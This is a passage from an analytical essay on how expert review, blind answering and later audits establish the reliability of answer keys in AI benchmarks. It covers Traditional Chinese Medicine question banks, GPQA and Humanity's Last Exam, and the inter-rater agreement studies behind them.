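The paper describes 450 reviewed items but apparently reports DeepSeek's results on 447, one fewer in each of the three sets. The experts may have rejected one item from each set after the item table was made, but a software error seems more likely because the loss is the same in all three. For example, a script that treats the first question in each file as column headings would have this effect. One item changes a score by less than a point, so DeepSeek would still lead. A count of dropped items would have explained the difference or exposed the mistake.

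### The same group's second attempt

TCM-5CEval is about five times as large as the first benchmark. Its table lists 2,260 items in total, of which 555 are open-ended. The difficulty counts match the totals in every row. The items come from exercise sets for 30 courses, including the two specialties missing from the first benchmark.

The description of the review is also a little better. Huang and colleagues say that experts from two institutions curated and validated all the content. One is the lead author's university, Shanghai University of Traditional Chinese Medicine. None of the authors lists the other, the China Academy of Chinese Medical Sciences, as an affiliation, so at least some of the experts probably came from outside the team. The review's stated aims are now accuracy and "clinical relevance", with no mention of representativeness. The paper still doesn't give the number of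 experts, their level of agreement or the number of items they changed.

The new benchmark bases its five categories on official Chinese catalogues of degree subjects and hospital departments. These catalogues supply topics for a test blueprint but not the share of items each topic should get. The classics have 628 items, or 28% of the bank, and core knowledge has 270, or 12%. The paper doesn't explain why the classics have more than twice as many, though there may be a good reason. Its table counts items by format and difficulty, not by course, so it doesn't show how many of the 2,260 items concern the eyes.

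The open-ended items are harder to review than multiple-choice questions, where a reviewer has to confirm that one option is right and the other four are wrong. For an open question about a treatment plan, the reviewer has to decide whether the reference answer includes everything a good answer should, and whether a practitioner could sensibly propose something else. Two reviewers could easily disagree about this, so agreement figures would be especially useful for these items.

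### Banks built from exams

A team that takes its questions from a licensing exam has an advantage, because an exam board has already chosen the items and their proportions. MTCMB has 7,100 items in 12 parts, and 6,000 of them are exam questions. Kong and colleagues say they curated and reviewed all the data with certified practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine. Their overview table describes only three parts as "expert-verified", and these contain 300 items in total, or 4% of the bank. For the exam questions, the table gives their origin instead.

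That is reasonable if the origin is clear, but the table and the text give different origins. The table lists the largest part, with 4,800 items, as eight complete real exams, while the text describes them as mock exams. An examining board reviews its official exams, but a publisher or a cram school may have written a mock exam in a hurry. The table also lists pediatric and gynecological datasets as the source of the 200 diagnosis cases, but the text adds internal medicine and surgery, so readers can't tell which specialties the cases represent.

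Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TCM-Eval*, describe a stricter procedure. Their benchmark has 6,099 multiple-choice questions, 5,499 from ten years of the national licensing exam and 600 that practitioners wrote for it. Independent reviewers checked the wording and answer of every question over several rounds, and the team excluded items that were ambiguous or had more than one plausible answer. The team also reports using "inter-rater consistency" to ensure accuracy, but gives no figure for agreement between reviewers.

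The paper's table of items gives a hint about what the reviewers excluded. A full exam has 600 questions, 150 in each of four units. For four of the ten years (2007, 2013, 2016 and 2022), the benchmark has all 600. Unless the team replaced rejected items, the reviewers excluded none of these 2,400 questions, perhaps because the exam board had done its job well. For 2003, the benchmark has exactly 135 questions in every unit, which looks more like the loss of a block of questions than the result of reviewers judging them one by one. It has only 370 questions from 2024, and the paper doesn't say whether reviewers rejected the others or the team never obtained them.

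One question in the paper shows how hard it is to apply the rule about plausible answers. It asks which examination is "most commonly used for definitive diagnosis" of epidemic meningitis. DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model, chose a culture of spinal fluid, on the grounds that growing the bacterium is the gold standard. The team's own model chose a stained smear taken from spots on the skin, which is faster. Cheng and colleagues treat the smear as correct and attribute DeepSeek-R1's answer to a lack of TCM knowledge. But the question is about bacteriology, not TCM, and its wording is ambiguous, because "definitive" favours the culture and "most commonly used" may favour the smear. They present the question as a case study, so it may not be in the benchmark itself. Still, they chose it as a clear example of one model being right and another wrong, even though many doctors would probably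 choose the culture.

It is also unclear whether "independent" means that the reviewers worked separately from one another or that they had no connection with the project. One of the institutions behind the paper is a company, Beijing Zhimingtang Technology, and the paper introduces a model called ZhiMingTang, which comes first on the benchmark with about 96%. This is a reason to say who the reviewers were, though it doesn't make the answer keys wrong.

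### Written rules for reviewers

*LINGLANMIDIAN* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its expert review more fully than the other benchmark papers in this group. Its benchmark, LingLanMedBench, has 25,620 items, and a language model wrote nearly half of them.

The team generated questions on basic knowledge by giving the model Qwen3-32B batches of up to 20 facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as which herb has which effect. It used a similar method for questions on patent medicines, the ready-made TCM products sold in packets. Each process produced hundreds of thousands of candidate questions. Simple text rules and a language model screened out the weak and repetitive ones, and licensed practitioners reviewed the rest. The final bank has 5,840 questions on basic knowledge and 5,948 on patent medicines.

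The supplement required the experts to check answers against standard textbooks and works such as the Chinese pharmacopoeia, without consulting language models. If it was unclear whether a fill-in question called for a symptom or a pattern, they had to rewrite it to specify which. They also had to list all acceptable answers, replace partly correct options, and discard items they couldn't repair. A reviewer who followed these rules would have caught the faulty question about wind-cold.

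The paper doesn't report agreement between the experts or the number of items they changed. The final counts don't reveal either figure, because they combine the effects of software screening and practitioner review. If the model wrote 200,000 candidate questions on basic knowledge, fewer than 3% were kept, but the software may have removed almost all the others before a practitioner saw them. The practitioners might have rejected half of the questions they reviewed, or hardly any. The order of the filters also affects coverage, since practitioners can't restore a good question that the software has already deleted.

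Reading the items one by one wouldn't reveal whether they favour the model that wrote them, Qwen3-32B, which the team later tested. On the single-choice questions about basic knowledge, Qwen3-32B tied for first place with 86.1%, while a much larger model from the same family scored 85.0%. The difference is too small to prove anything, and the larger model did better on the multiple-choice questions, with 61.3% to 56.3%.

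For the clinical part, the team started with more than 13,000 case records and kept 2,000 that had complete examination notes and a prescription of at least five herbs. The five-herb minimum presumably removes thin records, but it also removes some good ones. The classic formula Mahuang Tang has four ingredients, so a patient who received exactly that formula could not be included.

Each of the 2,000 cases then yields three single-choice questions, on the pattern, the treatment principle and the prescription. Software finds the 1,000 most similar cases and takes the four wrong options from the less similar of these. Each wrong option is therefore a decision a physician actually made for a somewhat similar patient. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that one set of signs may fit several legitimate patterns, so some of these options could be defensible. The general review rules apply to every dataset,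 but the account of these 6,000 questions describes only the software.

Experts can also write the answers instead of reviewing them. According to Hua and colleagues, experts annotated 300 cases from the internet, classical literature and hospital records for *TCMEval-SDT* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2025). A model has to extract the patient's signs, infer the cause of the illness, name the pattern and explain the reasoning. The experts' annotations serve as the answer key, and most of the answers can't be looked up in a book, so a second expert would have to work through the same cases to show how much the answers depend on who wrote them.

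### A tick for everyone

The five reviews with a written description compare as follows. The last column covers only what the papers report alongside that description.

| Benchmark | Who reviewed | What they reviewed | How | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCM-3CEval | "TCM experts" | 450 items, for accuracy and representativeness | Reviewed and revised | None |
| TCM-5CEval | Experts from two named institutions | 2,260 items, for accuracy and clinical relevance | Curated and validated | None |
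| MTCMB | Certified practitioners | 7,100 items, with 300 marked "expert-verified" | Worked with the team | None |
| TCM-Eval | A team of physicians | Wording and answers of 6,099 items | Several rounds, with ambiguous items excluded | "Inter-rater consistency", without a figure |
| LingLanMedBench | Experts, including licensed practitioners | 25,620 items, for wording, terms, options and answers | Written rules and reference books, without language models | Final number of items |

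A yes-or-no label hides these differences. Cheng and colleagues compare seven TCM datasets in a table with a column headed "Expert-Reviewed". TCM-3CEval, which describes its review in one sentence, gets the same tick as TCM-Eval, which reports several rounds of independent checking. The only dataset without a tick is TCMBench, an earlier bank of licensing questions, but Hua and colleagues report that experts filtered its questions and students checked them. The two teams disagree about either the facts or what counts as expert review, which the column doesn't define.

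Authors' claims about what their scores show vary less than their expert reviews do. Huang and colleagues think DeepSeek's result on the classics in TCM-3CEval suggests that it has internalised TCM's "way of knowing". Cheng and colleagues conclude that their model has expert-level knowledge and reasoning, partly because it far exceeds the licensing exam's pass mark of 60. Both conclusions need evidence of construct validity, which even a perfect review of the answer keys can't supply on its own.

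### How other fields compare

Short reports of this kind also appear outside Chinese medicine. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A team of 29 experts read the papers and recorded how each benchmark's creators defined its subject, chose its items and justified their conclusions.

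They found that 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and that 27.0% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, taking items because they are easy to get. Banks of old exam questions and textbook exercises fit that description fairly well. Convenience sampling isn't always a fault. A complete licensing exam keeps the examiners' choice of topics and proportions, a benefit that is lost when thirty exercises are taken from a textbook by some unstated method.

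Bean and colleagues also report that agreement among their own readers was 0.524, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is modest, which is a reason to treat the percentages as approximate. Readers could disagree about a paper like TCM-3CEval, for example, because one might count a sentence about expert review as evidence of validity and another might not.

Bean and colleagues published an unflattering figure, so readers can discount the results accordingly. If experts disagree this often about what is in a paper in their own field, TCM practitioners deciding which pattern fits a patient probably disagree at least as often. A benchmark team that doesn't measure this disagreement will record one side's answer as correct.

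### Good reviews with poor descriptions

A review may have been thorough even if the paper describes it only briefly. The experts who reviewed TCM-3CEval may have spent weeks on the 450 items, argued over every doubtful answer key and discarded dozens of items. Authors have limited space, and most of their readers want to know which model ranked first. Some teams may also consider checking the questions too routine to describe.

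LingLanMedBench reports sensible rules for its expert review, but they only describe what the experts were supposed to do. A practitioner tired from reviewing many questions about patent medicines may have approved some at a glance, and readers could not tell this from the rules.

Small mistakes in a paper are weak evidence about the quality of its questions. In TCM-Eval, the subtotals for the four units add up to 5,729 items, not the reported 6,099. The difference of 370 is the number of questions from the 2024 exam, so somebody probably added that exam and forgot to update one column. This proofreading error gives little reason to doubt the answer keys. The missing specialties in TCM-3CEval are more serious because they concern the content of the test.

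A thin description usually gives the reader no reason either to trust the bank or to distrust it. The authors could often supply the missing details in an email or a revised paragraph, since the edited files may still exist. Outsiders can also examine the questions themselves, if they have them. The LingLanMedBench team has published its questions and scoring software but is withholding the reference answers until a journal accepts the paper. Until then, a practitioner can judge whether a question is clear but can't check whether its reference answer is right.

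## Experts answering the questions themselves

In blind answering, experts answer a question without seeing the key, and someone then compares their answer with it. Practitioners are well placed to test LingLanMedBench this way because the release of its reference answers is delayed. They can answer the questions now and compare their answers with the key when it comes out.

### Why hide the key

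A reviewer who can see the answer key only has to find a reason to accept it, which is easy with the faulty wind-cold question. Without the key, the reviewer has to choose between Mahuang Tang and Guizhi Tang, and may then notice that the question omits whether the patient is sweating. Even if nobody notices, the team can tell something is wrong if five practitioners split between the two formulas.

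An experiment designed to test an AI assistant also suggests that practitioners readily accept an answer they are shown. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), ten TCM practitioners worked through five cases both alone and with a complete plan from the language model DeepSeek-R1. They adopted 74% of the model's decisions unchanged, modified 24% and rejected fewer than 2%. Their average time per case fell from 479 seconds alone to 163 with the model's plan. The precautions in their plans averaged 2.39 points when they worked alone, but scored exactly 4 in all 50 plans they produced with the model's help.

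Following the model's plans was sensible here, because expert raters scored them higher than the practitioners' own. The experiment included no deliberately bad plans, so it doesn't show how many errors the practitioners would have caught. A benchmark team could measure this for its own reviewers by planting 50 wrong answer keys in its bank, showing the keys to half of the reviewers and having the other half answer without seeing them.

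Blind answering takes longer than reading, and it leaves the team with a pile of mismatches, many of them the experts' own mistakes. Suppose a bank has 1,000 items, 50 of them miskeyed. Each expert works independently, gives the true answer 60% of the time and picks each of the four wrong options 10% of the time. The team could then look for errors in several ways:

| What the team looks for | Items found | Miskeyed items among them |
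|---|---|---|
| A single expert disagrees with the key | 425 | 45 |
| Three experts all disagree with the key | 97 | 36 |
| Three experts all choose the same other option | 15 | 11 |

A single expert's disagreement with the key is weak evidence that the key is wrong, because the key is right on 380 of the 425 items where that expert disagrees. When three experts all choose the same other option, the key is probably wrong, so a team should record which option each expert chose, not only whether it matched the key. But flagging only these items misses 39 of the 50 miskeyed ones. If the experts and the key rely on the same faulty textbook, their answers will match and the check will miss the error.

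### What 101 practitioners made of a licensing exam

Huang and colleagues ran a large test of this method on TCMQA, the bank of 38,279 licensing questions. They drew 6,000 items, divided them into blocks of 150 and assigned each block to three licensed practitioners. A web application showed one item at a time. Before learning whether their answer matched the key, practitioners answered the item, labelled its subject and rated its difficulty from 1 to 5. They could also flag it as defective at this stage. The 101 practitioners gave 15,151 answers, and 4,801 items received three answers each.

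Individual practitioners matched the key on 62% of those items. At least two of the three practitioners matched it on 64.94%.

| Practitioners who matched the key | Items | Expected if they succeeded or failed independently |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1,696 | 1,171 |
| 2 of 3 | 1,422 | 2,110 |
| 1 of 3 | 1,067 | 1,267 |
| 0 of 3 | 616 | 254 |

The practitioners tended to miss the same items. Any two who answered the same item were both right or both wrong about 65% of the time, compared with 53% expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.263, calculated from whether each answer was right rather than which option was chosen.

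Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the model that led on the shared items, matched the key on 87.34% of the 616 items that all three licensed practitioners missed. That is slightly better than its 86.73% on all 4,801 items, even though the 616 are the obvious place to look for wrong keys. Qwen2-7B-Instruct is a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and anyone can download its weights.

### Who was wrong?

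The practitioners may have made mistakes. Their median time was 23.5 seconds per item, so a block of 150 took roughly an hour. They spent barely longer on the items they rated hardest (23.6 seconds) than on those they rated easiest (20.3 seconds), which looks more like giving up on hard questions than working them out. They did worst on regulation, where the vote was correct on only 50.9% of items, and best on diagnosis, at 73.0%. A practitioner who passed the exam years ago could easily have forgotten the rules on drug control, and some may never have learned them if they were licensed outside mainland China. The paper doesn't say where they are licensed, but its interface uses traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong but not on the mainland.

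The answer keys could also be wrong. Huang and colleagues say that they excluded flagged items from the final results, but they don't say how many, and their counts suggest that they removed few or none. At 150 items each, 101 practitioners should have given 15,150 answers, and the paper reports 15,151. The comparison uses 4,801 items, one more than 32 complete blocks of 150. Removing flagged items would probably have left totals further from a multiple of 150. Either the practitioners flagged almost nothing, which would be surprising in a bank that software extracted from PDFs, or the flagged items are still in the results.

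The published figures allow a rough check on the answer keys. A wrong key makes test-takers who know the subject miss the item, so wrong keys raise the number of items that two such test-takers both miss. The practitioners' vote missed 35.1% of the items and Qwen2-7B missed 13.3%. If those misses were unrelated, both would miss 4.7% of the items, and both actually missed 4.8%. If 5% of the keys were wrong, both missed all of those items, and their other mistakes were unrelated, both would miss about 7.6%. Wrong keys therefore seem to be rare, provided that the model was answering from knowledge of the subject.

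The Qwen models may have seen some of the questions in training. Part of the bank comes from a web archive of old licensing papers, which Alibaba could also have used to train them. A model that had memorised the recorded answers would match the key even where the key was wrong. The scores give some reason to suspect this. Qwen2-7B matched 76.7% of the single-answer items in the whole bank but 86.7% of the shared items, although the team drew the shared items from the same bank. All nine models that beat the practitioners are Qwen models, and all nine did better on the shared items than on the whole bank, by 4 to 10 points. Google's largest Gemma model and the largest OLMo model, from an American institute, did not. The shared items may include more of the web archive, or more topics that Chinese text covers well.

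The answer key may also be biased toward Qwen models. The team used another Qwen model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to convert the PDFs into structured items with their answers. If it sometimes supplied its own answer when it couldn't find one in the document, related models would tend to give the same answer. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but comparing a sample of keys with the original PDFs would settle it.

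The best evidence that most of the 616 keys are right comes from the weaker models. Gemma-3-12B matched the key on only 41% of the shared items, so it can't have memorised many of them, but 41% is still twice what guessing would give. If half of the 616 keys were wrong, it should score noticeably lower on those items. Huang and colleagues report that it doesn't, and that the accuracy of all 29 models is about the same whether none, some or all of the practitioners matched the key. So the practitioners were probably wrong on most of the 616 items, although a few dozen of the keys could still be wrong.

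The practitioners' difficulty ratings predicted their own results well but hardly predicted the models' results. The practitioners' vote scored 89.9% on the items they found easiest and 32.6% on the hardest. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, by contrast, six practitioners agreed on difficulty levels for 160 licensing questions, and all five models did worse on the advanced questions than on the basic ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 86% to 38%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 100% to 89%. Different instructions may explain this. The six practitioners had to agree on how hard each question was, whereas Huang and colleagues asked practitioners how hard they had personally found it, which may depend mostly on what they had forgotten.

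The team has released the practitioners' answers, so anyone can take the analysis further. A next step would be to count how many of the 616 items had the same option chosen by three practitioners. If people who miss a single-answer item pick at random among the other four options, three of them will all choose the same one 1 time in 16, or on about 39 of the 616 items. A much larger number would suggest wrong keys or a misconception many practitioners share. A few senior practitioners with reference books and no time limit could then check those items first. Larger models might also help, since all 29 in the study were small enough for ordinary users to run themselves.

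### Asking the experts what happened

Huang and colleagues collected practitioners' answers but don't report following up with them about the mismatches. Rein, Hou and colleagues did look into mismatches for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions they released in 2023. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions, each with four options. Two other experts in the same field then answered each question, and the writer could revise it after the first expert answered. Three skilled people from other fields also tried each question, with full access to the web.

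One of GPQA's creators explains the results in a post on an NYU site. The experts matched the key 65% of the time, so up to 35% of the questions could have been faulty. The team then read all of the experts' comments. In a quarter of the mismatches, the expert admitted to a mistake or described making one. Counting those as agreement gives

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.74

The remaining 26% could be errors by the expert or by the question's writer, and the team had no way to tell which.

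*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the outsiders got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing, despite spending more than half an hour on each question. Their answers are poor evidence about whether the answer keys are right, but they do show that a clever person with a search engine couldn't easily find the answers. A TCM benchmark could run the same test with doctors untrained in Chinese medicine. Items that these doctors answer correctly after a few minutes online mostly test whether someone can look things up.

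Most people who cite GPQA now use Diamond, its hardest 198 questions. According to the NYU post, a question could enter this set if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other had clearly made a mistake. LabIndex, a secondary source, gives expert accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. That would be 322 of 396 answers, so one expert would have initially answered incorrectly on 74 of the 198 questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives expert accuracy on Diamond as 65%, but that figure comes from the full collection. Human scores on Diamond don't mean very much, because the team chose the questions by looking at how people had answered them.

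Experts can also agree with a key for bad reasons, or when the question is faulty. In one quantum physics question discussed in the NYU post, the wording assigned certain operators to a state when they belong to a process, and one formula was wrong. The first expert admitted to a careless slip and liked the question a lot. The second noticed the bad wording, but the writer could revise a question only after the first expert's answer, so the wording stayed. After the release, another physicist could still tell that the recorded answer was correct, because it met general mathematical conditions for such answers. Blind answering is therefore better at finding wrong keys than at finding badly written questions, because a good expert can often guess what the writer meant.

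GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. By September 2026, several models scored around 95%, and Vals AI says on its *GPQA Diamond* page that it has stopped running the test on new models. Artificial Analysis puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. LabIndex reports an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions, or roughly 16 of the 198, may be invalid. A model that answered every valid question correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 94%. Higher scores could mean that the estimate is slightly too high, that models have seen the questions, or, as the NYU post anticipated, that models have become good at predicting the writers' mistakes.

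The whole exercise cost about $120,000, not counting the creator's own salary. The team paid nearly $100 an hour on average. The post allows 15 minutes for each expert's answer, roughly 40 times as long as TCMQA's practitioners took. At those rates, two expert answers to every item would cost about $1.9 million for TCMQA and about $22,500 for a bank of 450 items, such as TCM-3CEval. Many research groups could afford the smaller amount.

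Keeping only the questions that experts answer correctly also reduces coverage. If Huang and colleagues kept only the items that all three practitioners answered correctly, 1,696 of the 4,801 would remain. This would probably remove a larger share of the regulation questions than of the diagnosis questions, because the practitioners knew less about regulation, so the remaining questions would test less of what the licensing exam requires.

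### Two practitioners, one patient

GPQA could settle some mismatches because an expert who has made a slip in physics can usually recognise it. But two practitioners who name different patterns for the same patient may both stand by their answers. Several teams have measured how often practitioners disagree like this, and the results mostly suggest that a single correct answer is hard to establish.

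In *The variability of TCM pattern diagnosis and herbal prescription on rheumatoid arthritis patients* (2004), Zhang and colleagues had three practitioners diagnose the same group of about 40 patients. All three had at least five years' experience and had completed a five-year program in herbal medicine. Any two practitioners gave the same diagnosis for only 26% to 33% of the patients. Agreement was much higher when the researchers split the diagnoses into separate terms and counted a shared term, such as "cold" or "heat", as a match.

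Part of this disagreement could arise because patients tell different practitioners different things. Schnyer, McKnight and colleagues (2019), in *Can Reliability of the Chinese Medicine Diagnostic Process Be Improved?*, removed that source of variation by showing 38 acupuncturists the same videotaped interviews with ten women who had painful periods, along with a picture of each woman's tongue and a description of her pulse. The median kappa for agreement was still only 0.26. A benchmark is similar in that everyone who answers a case sees the same information.

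Specialists also disagree when they work from written cases. In *Inter-Rater Reliability of Kampo Diagnosis for Chronic Diseases*, Maeda-Minami, Yoshino and colleagues (2021) gave three specialists documents about 64 patients. They split diagnosis in Kampo, the Japanese branch of the tradition, into three parts. Agreement was 86% on whether the patient's condition was deficiency or excess, with partial credit for near misses, 65% on cold or heat, and 36% on *qi* (roughly, vital energy), blood and fluids. A benchmark with questions only on cold and heat could therefore have a fairly dependable answer key, but one that requires the full pattern would not.

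The most worrying result comes from *Effects of Diagnostic Errors in Pattern Differentiation and Acupuncture Prescription*, which used simulated patients whose correct pattern the team already knew. The six raters were all practising clinicians, and five of them taught postgraduates. Their agreement was slight on both the patterns and which acupuncture points to use. Most were no better than chance at naming the correct pattern, though they did better at identifying the affected organs. Simulated patients may be unusual in ways that confuse clinicians, so this is weaker evidence about real practice than about written cases.

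Agreement can be much better. In *Interrater Reliability of Chinese Medicine Diagnosis in People with Prediabetes* (Grant, Schnyer and colleagues, 2013), two practitioners who had trained at the same university assessed 27 people with raised blood sugar but not diabetes. Both read the same completed questionnaires, used the same structured form and chose the main diagnostic pattern from a short list. They agreed on the main pattern for 70% of the patients, with a kappa of 0.56, but on the main pattern and all the secondary ones for only 41%. Their notes showed that patients had told them different things, and that they had judged tongues and pulses differently and given the same symptoms different weight.

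Conditions in an ordinary clinic are less favourable to agreement. In *Consensus in Traditional Chinese Medical Diagnosis in Open Populations* (2019), two or three practitioners at a university clinic in Sydney diagnosed each of 35 patients with all sorts of complaints, choosing up to three diagnostic patterns from a list of 56. Agreement on patterns was 23%.

Training might help, but the evidence conflicts. Zhang and colleagues repeated their study in 2008 after training the same three practitioners, and pairs of them agreed on 63% to 86% of 42 patients. That is a very large improvement, but the team may also have counted matches more generously the second time, and it had no untrained group for comparison. Schnyer and colleagues randomly assigned practitioners to training or no training, and to a structured or an ordinary questionnaire. Neither the training nor the type of questionnaire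 made a statistically significant difference.

These studies are small, and *A review of the reliability of traditional East Asian medicine diagnoses* found few of them, with widely varying results. Kappa can also make agreement look worse than it is. In a 2004 study of back pain by MacPherson and colleagues, one pair of practitioners agreed on 75% of 12 patients and still had a kappa of zero. That can happen when nearly every patient gets the same diagnosis, because chance agreement is then very high. *Appropriate Statistics for Determining Chance-Removed Interpractitioner Agreement* (2019) recommends a different measure for this reason. But kappa doesn't explain the low figures from Zhang's first study and the Sydney clinic, which are plain percentages.

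The problem extends beyond Chinese medicine. Grant and colleagues point out that agreement is generally low when a diagnosis depends on subjective judgement, as with schizophrenia and suspected stroke.

### A key from one clinician's record

Disagreement on this scale matters most when the key comes from a case record. Suppose that, given a certain patient, half of all competent practitioners would diagnose pattern A, 30% would diagnose B and 20% would diagnose C. The key is whichever of these the treating physician happened to record. Over many cases like this, a second practitioner would match the key with probability

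0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

A model that always gave the most popular answer would match the answer key half the time. It would beat the typical practitioner by 12 points without being any better at diagnosis. No person or model that saw only the written case could expect to score above 50%. A model that scored 90% on such a bank would have either learned something about those particular physicians or seen the records.

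Multiple choice makes the problem smaller when the other options are plainly wrong, which may not be true of LingLanMedBench's case questions.

A team could apply a rule like GPQA's and keep only the cases on which other practitioners confirm the recorded pattern. Of LingLanMedBench's 2,000 cases, about 180 would remain if two more practitioners each matched the record 30% of the time, as in Zhang's first study, and about 980 if they each matched it 70% of the time, as in Grant's. Both figures assume that the two practitioners answer independently and name the pattern without seeing a list of options. The remaining cases would be the clear-cut ones, which are suitable for testing whether a model knows the basic patterns but exclude the patients for whom a practitioner might want a second opinion.

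A less strict approach is to collect diagnoses from several practitioners for each case and give a model credit in proportion to how many of them chose its answer. In the example, A would earn 0.5 points, B 0.3 and C 0.2. The team could score each practitioner against the others in the same way, to show whether a model that earned 45% of the points had done badly or had matched the practitioners.

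## Later audits of banks that experts had approved

Blind answering is most useful before a team releases its bank. After release, people find errors mainly through audits, which systematically re-examine the items and are often done by people who had no part in writing them. Auditors have looked especially closely at Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a bank of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Experts approved it in two rounds of review, but auditors still found many problems.

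### Five minutes per question

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in early 2025, when leading models already scored above 90% on older tests of general knowledge. They wanted questions that models couldn't answer. The paper of the same name (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how they collected these questions.

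Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Each contributor had to supply an answer and a worked solution.

Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on several leading models. An exact-answer question could pass only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that might be luck. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

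Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then read the questions. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its writer improve it. In the second, organisers and reviewers chose the best questions for the final set. The organisers told reviewers to spend three to five minutes on each question and let them skip checking the answer if that would take more than five.

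That is an understandable way to sort 13,000 questions, because even five minutes on each takes about 1,100 hours. But HLE's questions are supposed to be hard for specialists, so many of the answers would take much longer than five minutes to check, and those are the answers a writer is most likely to get wrong. The organisers acknowledge this limitation in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper in *Nature*. They didn't expect reviewers to verify every solution in full, so after the release they invited the public to report errors and offered a bounty.

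### How a filter for hard questions collects wrong answers

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because its answer key is wrong, and a filter that keeps only failed questions keeps both kinds. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys. If the models correctly answer all but 144 of the 950 sound questions and match only 2 of the 50 wrong keys, by luck or by making the same mistake as the writer, the filter keeps 144 sound questions and 48 with wrong keys.

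| Stage | Sound questions | Miskeyed questions | Share miskeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Left after the filter | 144 | 48 | 25% |
| Left after a review that catches 60% of wrong keys | 144 | 19 | 12% |

This filter keeps 19% of the questions, about the same share as HLE's filter. It raises the error rate from 5% to 25%, even though nobody is more careless than before. Without the filter, the same review would have lowered the rate to about 2%.

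Better models make the problem worse. If they missed only 48 of the sound questions, half of the questions that passed the filter would be miskeyed.

The general formula is

share miskeyed after the filter = *πc* / *f*

where *π* is the share of miskeyed items before the filter, *c* is the share of miskeyed items that survive it, and *f* is the share of all items that survive it. In the example, this is 0.05 × 0.96 / 0.192, or 25%.

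Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on photographs. People have twice relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, so Guo could apply various filters and count the wrong labels among the images each filter kept. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 models in one group misclassified. Only 11% of these 1,892 were what the designer of such a filter wants, correctly labelled pictures of a single object.

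Guo's figures also imply that only about a fifth of the wrong labels passed the strictest filter, compared with 96% of the wrong keys in the example. The models had trained on ImageNet labels and may have learned some of the same mistakes. A model is probably much less likely to match a wrong HLE key by accident, especially if the key is a number. But we can't tell how far HLE's filter raised the error rate, because nobody knows how many of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys.

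Careful selection after filtering may undo the damage. ImageNet-A, another set of difficult pictures, consists of images that a model misclassified and that people then selected as clear pictures of single objects. An annotator for Guo's study found wrong labels on about 10% of a sample from it, no more than in ImageNet itself. ImageNet-A's filter was also unusual in that the model could choose among only 200 of the 1,000 labels, a restriction that Guo found weakens the effect.

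Medical questions that every model fails can look suspicious too. The twelve models in *From Small to Large* (2026) all missed the same 107 medical questions. One of these refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain. In another, the marked answer is to check the patient's pulse, but every model chose to assess the patient and call for help. A third has garbled text in the option marked correct. Some of the 107 are probably faulty, but twelve models can share a misconception, and no independent clinician has checked the questions.

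### Is it 29% or 18%?

In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's text-only questions in chemistry and biology. It found peer-reviewed evidence that directly conflicted with the recorded answer for 29% of them, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes these answers as "incorrect or misleading", a slightly broader category.

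One question was about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The recorded answer was oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it is probably a solid and may be too reactive to count as noble, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases don't include it. A reviewer with five minutes could easily approve the question after seeing that oganesson is in the noble gas column of the periodic table.

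Another of FutureHouse's objections is weaker. The keyed answer to a question about snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, is that people have recorded the adults feeding on nectar. FutureHouse couldn't find good evidence of this, but a record could still exist.

The organisers responded by reviewing a set of biology, chemistry and health questions themselves. Phan and colleagues put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18% for those questions and 15.4% for the whole public set.

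Much of the gap between 29% and 18% comes from how many people have to object before a question counts as faulty. The organisers reached 18% by using several reviewers and letting the question's writer reply. When they counted every question to which a single expert objected, their figure rose to 25%. If 18% of the questions are faulty and a lone expert catches them all, that expert would have to object mistakenly to only one sound question in 12 to produce 25%.

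The two groups also applied different standards. FutureHouse looked for conflicts with published papers. According to the organisers, some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which papers may not cover, and some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. The organisers also found cases where one reviewer knew of something essential, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed.

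These are fair points, but the organisers' method may err in the other direction. Reviewers may defer too easily to a question's writer, who usually knows more about the question than anyone else in the discussion and may have a prize or co-authorship at stake. A question that its writer has to explain to other specialists may also be unclear, even if the answer is right.

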